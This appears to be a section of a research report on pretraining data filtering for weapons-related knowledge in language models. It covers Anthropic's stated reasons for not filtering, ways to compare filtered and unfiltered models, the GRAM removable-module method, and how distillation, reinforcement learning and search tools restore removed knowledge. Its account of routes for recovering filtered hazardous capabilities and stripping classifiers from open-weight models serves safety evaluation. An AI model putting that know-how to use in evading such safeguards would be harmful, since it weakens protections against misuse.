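A developer's reported "safety filtering" may not cover weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data from the language model's training data, and leaves detection of "individual harms" for the future.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma among the production models trained on filtered data. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much compute that took, so developers' filters are hard to compare.

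### Wei's account and O'Brien's questions

The most informative public remarks from a frontier developer came in 2026 from Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic. He explained on X why the company had considered filtering information about chemical and biological weapons out of its pretraining data and decided against it.

Wei acknowledged that filtering is appealing because if a model knows nothing about a dangerous subject, nobody can get help with it by tricking the model or stealing it. But Anthropic found that removing only very specific information had "relatively small effects" on what its models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought effective filtering would probably require removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful for science.

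Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering that material too, but it "wasn't enough assurance against misuse". The company preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen users' questions and the model's answers, because it could update them quickly against new attacks. Wei didn't rule out filtering for subjects with few harmless uses, such as research on controlling AI systems.

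Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but thought it left important questions unanswered:

- How much dangerous ability did the models lose, and how much related harmless knowledge, compared with an unfiltered baseline?
- Was the filter a simple word list or a pipeline with several stages?
- Did Anthropic try to restore lost harmless knowledge with further training on safe text?
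- Did it replace the removed documents with harmless ones on neighboring subjects?
- Did it use textbook-style questions or practical tasks written by experts?
- Did it run these experiments or extrapolate from simpler ones?

Without the answers, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether filtering failed or this filter was poor. Still, Wei's account and the published experiments conflict less than they seem to. O'Brien's team measured factual knowledge in a 7-billion-parameter model, while Wei was asking whether a much more capable model with tools could help someone make a weapon, so a filter could pass the first test and fail the second. In Anthropic's published experiment, filtering cut the margin over chance on hazardous questions by a third, which might also count as a "relatively small" effect.

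They were also considering different ways of releasing a model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can use classifiers instead of a filter, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the classifiers. O'Brien also questioned whether a company has to choose between safety and usefulness to science. The company could offer most people a filtered model and train a copy on the removed text for registered biologists.

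O'Brien said that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, a safety lab he helped build, wanted to study how filtering scales but lacked the compute. He hoped they could do it in 2026, perhaps in the second half. Neither group appears to have published such a study by early December.

### Splitting a run before annealing

As in the two-by-two design, a developer can anneal two copies of one pretrained model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. At O'Brien and colleagues' token counts, the second annealing run adds 9% to the compute needed to train one model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) similarly used a single run until midtraining for an ordinary model and one with an extra intervention, at 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters.

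The comparison measures the effect of filtering the annealing data, given what the model has already learned. If the shared run was unfiltered, the model may already know the target subject. A small difference between the copies could then mean that the filter works badly or that it was applied too late.

Starting from a filtered run is more informative, because the difference then shows what unfiltered annealing teaches a model that has had little training on the subject.

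Neither version can show the effect of filtering the main stage. The developer could split the run earlier, but this takes more compute. Rathi and Radford found that filters that start late are less effective, so even an earlier split would underestimate the effect of filtering from the start.

The developer also has to decide where annealing ends. O'Brien notes that the midtraining data for Olmo, a family of open models, contains many reasoning examples similar to those used in later fine-tuning. If midtraining and fine-tuning both include specialist biology, the filter should cover both.

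### Adding the removed text back

A developer that has already trained a filtered model can continue training one copy on the removed text and a second copy on the same amount of ordinary text. The first copy substitutes for a matched model trained without the filter, and the second controls for the extra training. The difference between them shows how much a model of that size learns from the removed text.

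Suppose a developer filters 80 trillion tokens and removes 1% of them. One pass over the removed text, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, takes 1.6 trillion tokens, or 2% of the original run. Both copies together take 4%. For a model that cost as much to train as Grok 4, that is about $20 million instead of $490 million. If the developer follows O'Brien's suggestion and trains a version for biologists anyway, one of the two copies can be that product.

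The ordinary text in the mix is important. O'Brien has found that safety researchers often continue training without repeating any original data, and that their models then lose coherence and forget other things. The developer should also add the text before instruction tuning and give both copies the same later training.

Some evidence suggests that a model trained this way resembles one that saw the text from the start. Roland and colleagues started with an 800-million-parameter model trained only on general text, then trained separate copies on specialist subjects mixed with general text. The copies performed about as well as models that had seen the specialist text throughout training. But each subject had only about 40 million tokens, and the researchers warn that the results could diverge with a larger share of specialist text or repeated passes.

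Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested adding data back to filtered models that had true unfiltered twins. They studied protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences as other language models learn to predict text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins, then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins left out of their original training data.

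The added data almost fully restored performance on viral proteins. But by the time the 650-million-parameter model had caught up on them, its loss on other proteins had risen by 0.011 to 0.026, whereas the filter had changed that loss by no more than 0.008 at any model size. A developer who used the retrained model in place of the unfiltered twin would therefore have wrongly concluded that filtering improved performance on other proteins. Adding data back is a good way to measure the fall in target knowledge, which was at least ten times larger here, but a poor way to measure a small side effect on other knowledge.

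The compute needed for recovery rose with model size, reaching 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs ($47 to $79) at 3 billion parameters. By the 6 × N × D rule, recovery took 0.3 to 0.5 billion tokens at 150 million parameters, just over 1 billion at 650 million, and 0.8 to 1.3 billion at 3 billion. So the increase in compute from 650 million to 3 billion parameters may come entirely from the larger model using more compute per token. Proteins are very different from text, so these amounts may be a poor guide to how much text a language model would need.

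Adding text back can't reproduce the timing of ordinary pretraining. Text at the end of training may have an outsized effect, as Tice and colleagues found for behavior, but a model trained on the subject early has more time to connect it to everything else. The developer can test whether timing matters by training small models both ways, with the text included from the start and with it added back later, and comparing the results.

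### Removable modules

Instead of making copies, a developer can build a model whose specialist knowledge it can switch off. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, is a method for doing this that Roland and colleagues developed with Anthropic. It adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every layer of the network for each hazardous subject. The main neurons in a layer and the modules each process the input x, and the layer adds up the results:

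output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. In the experiment with an 800-million-parameter model, training worked as follows:

1. The researchers labeled the training text as general or as one of the same four specialist subjects as in their size ladder, such as virology.
2. For each batch of general text, the core made predictions and learned from its errors. In a fifth of these batches, one randomly chosen module was also on and learned too. This taught the core to work whether or not a module was on.
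3. For each batch of virology text, the core and the virology module made predictions together. The module always learned from the errors, but the training program froze the rest of the network about half of the time.
4. After training, the researchers set a module's m to 0 to remove its subject.

Because of the third step, most virology-specific knowledge ends up in the virology module. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen whenever the model trains on hazardous text. In this experiment they were frozen for only half of that text, so they could still learn some virology. Freezing them more often isolates virology better but makes the model worse at it when the module is on.

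One training run with four modules produces 16 models, since each module can be on or off. Turning all the modules off approximates a model trained with all four subjects filtered out, and turning them all on approximates an unfiltered one. Training takes about as much compute as for an ordinary model, and each active module adds 10% to the size of the layers it extends.

The approximation was close in small tests. In a test on children's stories, a 26-million-parameter model with one topic's module switched off had a compute ratio of 0.61 on that topic, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without those stories. The method's results also tracked those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. But at the largest size, the GRAM model did unexpectedly well on the virology it was meant to keep. The researchers attribute this to its settings, but the result shows that the approximation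 can diverge from filtering at the size where the developer most needs it.

GRAM may also remove knowledge better than a filter does, which would make it a misleading way to estimate a filter's effect. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data, the filtered models had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the removed subjects, because they trained on the unlabeled specialist text as if it were general. The GRAM model's ratio was 0.60. The researchers think that once a module specializes in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabeled text on that subject. That is good for safety, but a developer who used GRAM to predict the effect of a leaky filter would expect the filter to work much better than it does.

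Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in its production models. Roland and colleagues list instruction-tuning a GRAM model as an open problem. They measured only loss, so their experiments don't show what the modules contribute to practical tasks.

The table compares the extra compute for the three designs with that for one full run.

| Design | Extra compute | What it measures | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
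| Split before annealing | About 9% | The effect of filtering the annealing data | The effect of filtering the main stage |
| Add the removed text back | About 4% for two copies, if the filter removed 1% | What the removed text teaches a filtered model | Small collateral costs; the effect of seeing the text earlier |
| GRAM | No second run; a slightly larger model | The gap between having and lacking the knowledge | How much a real filter's missed documents teach |

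### What frontier training adds

Even a comparison of full-size matched models could give the wrong result if the developer tested them straight after pretraining. Frontier models go through further training and work with tools, and both can restore what a filter removed.

**Synthetic data.** Anthropic trained Mythos 5 and Fable 5 partly on text generated by other models. An unfiltered model that writes training text can pass on hazardous knowledge in wording the filter may not recognize. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the outputs of one or more teachers, carries the same risk. Beam was distilled from two teachers. Developers therefore have to filter generated text as well, and should report whether the models that produced it were trained on filtered data.

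OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models with reinforcement learning on problems from coding, mathematics, science and other fields. A model that practises science problems might learn methods the filter removed from its pretraining text. It might also get better at using the little it knows. The published filtering ladders end before reinforcement learning.

Long reasoning can partly make up for missing knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, longer reasoning raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 56.8% to 71.5%. The larger gpt-oss-120b, which probably knows more, scored 67.1% with short reasoning. A small model is only a crude stand-in for a filtered one, because filtering leaves general ability mostly intact, so a filtered frontier model might be better than a small model at working out what it is missing.

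**Search tools.** When the target text was in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use it almost as well as the unfiltered model, and a search tool can add such text to the prompt. Tools already narrow differences in knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard expert questions, gpt-oss-20b trailed gpt-oss-120b by 4.0 points without tools and 1.7 points with them. Wallace and colleagues report that browsing substantially improves performance on tests of biological risk.

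The developer should therefore test both models with and without search. Suppose that without search, the unfiltered model scores 60% and the filtered model scores 35%. With search, they score 70% and 65%. Search reduces the filter's effect from 25 points to 5, and the 5-point effect is the relevant one for a product that includes search.

Some critics conclude that filtering is pointless for such a product, because a company needs either good monitoring or a model that refuses to use hazardous text it finds online, and either would also protect an unfiltered model. In a discussion of GRAM, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues reply that a company can monitor the text a model reads and flag it before the model gives dangerous instructions. A model that has to read a lot of virology first also needs more compute than one that already knows it. Filtering is therefore a useful second layer if monitoring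 sometimes fails, but only when the company controls the servers.

### A checklist for claims that a filter works at scale

These questions apply to a model card or a research paper:

- **What was the filtered model compared with?** A matched twin is best, followed by copies split from one run.
- **What did the filter remove?** The token counts should include synthetic data and reinforcement-learning tasks.
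- **How much did the filter miss?** The developer should measure this separately for each hazardous topic.
- **Did the unfiltered model score well above chance?**
- **What happened to neighboring harmless subjects?** The developer should give the smallest drop its tests could have detected.
- **Which version of the model was tested?** It should be the finished model, with long reasoning and the tools that users will have.
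- **How much further training restores the knowledge?** This is essential if anyone can download the model.
- **Did the developer write down a forecast before the larger run?** Without one, it is easy to explain almost any result afterward.

A useful forecast names the measurement, the predicted difference and a range, and states which result would count as failure. Suppose a developer adds the removed text back to small models of several sizes and also trains matched models on unfiltered data to check the method. It then predicts the result for a large model trained with 100 times the compute: the copy given the removed text will beat the control by 15 points on a practical biology test, with a 90% range of 8 to 22. The developer publishes this prediction before making the two copies. A difference of 14 points would support the trend. A difference of 3 would mean either that the large filtered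 model has learned most of the subject some other way or that the removed text no longer helps much with the task. The filtered model's own score would show which explanation is right, so the forecast should include that score too.
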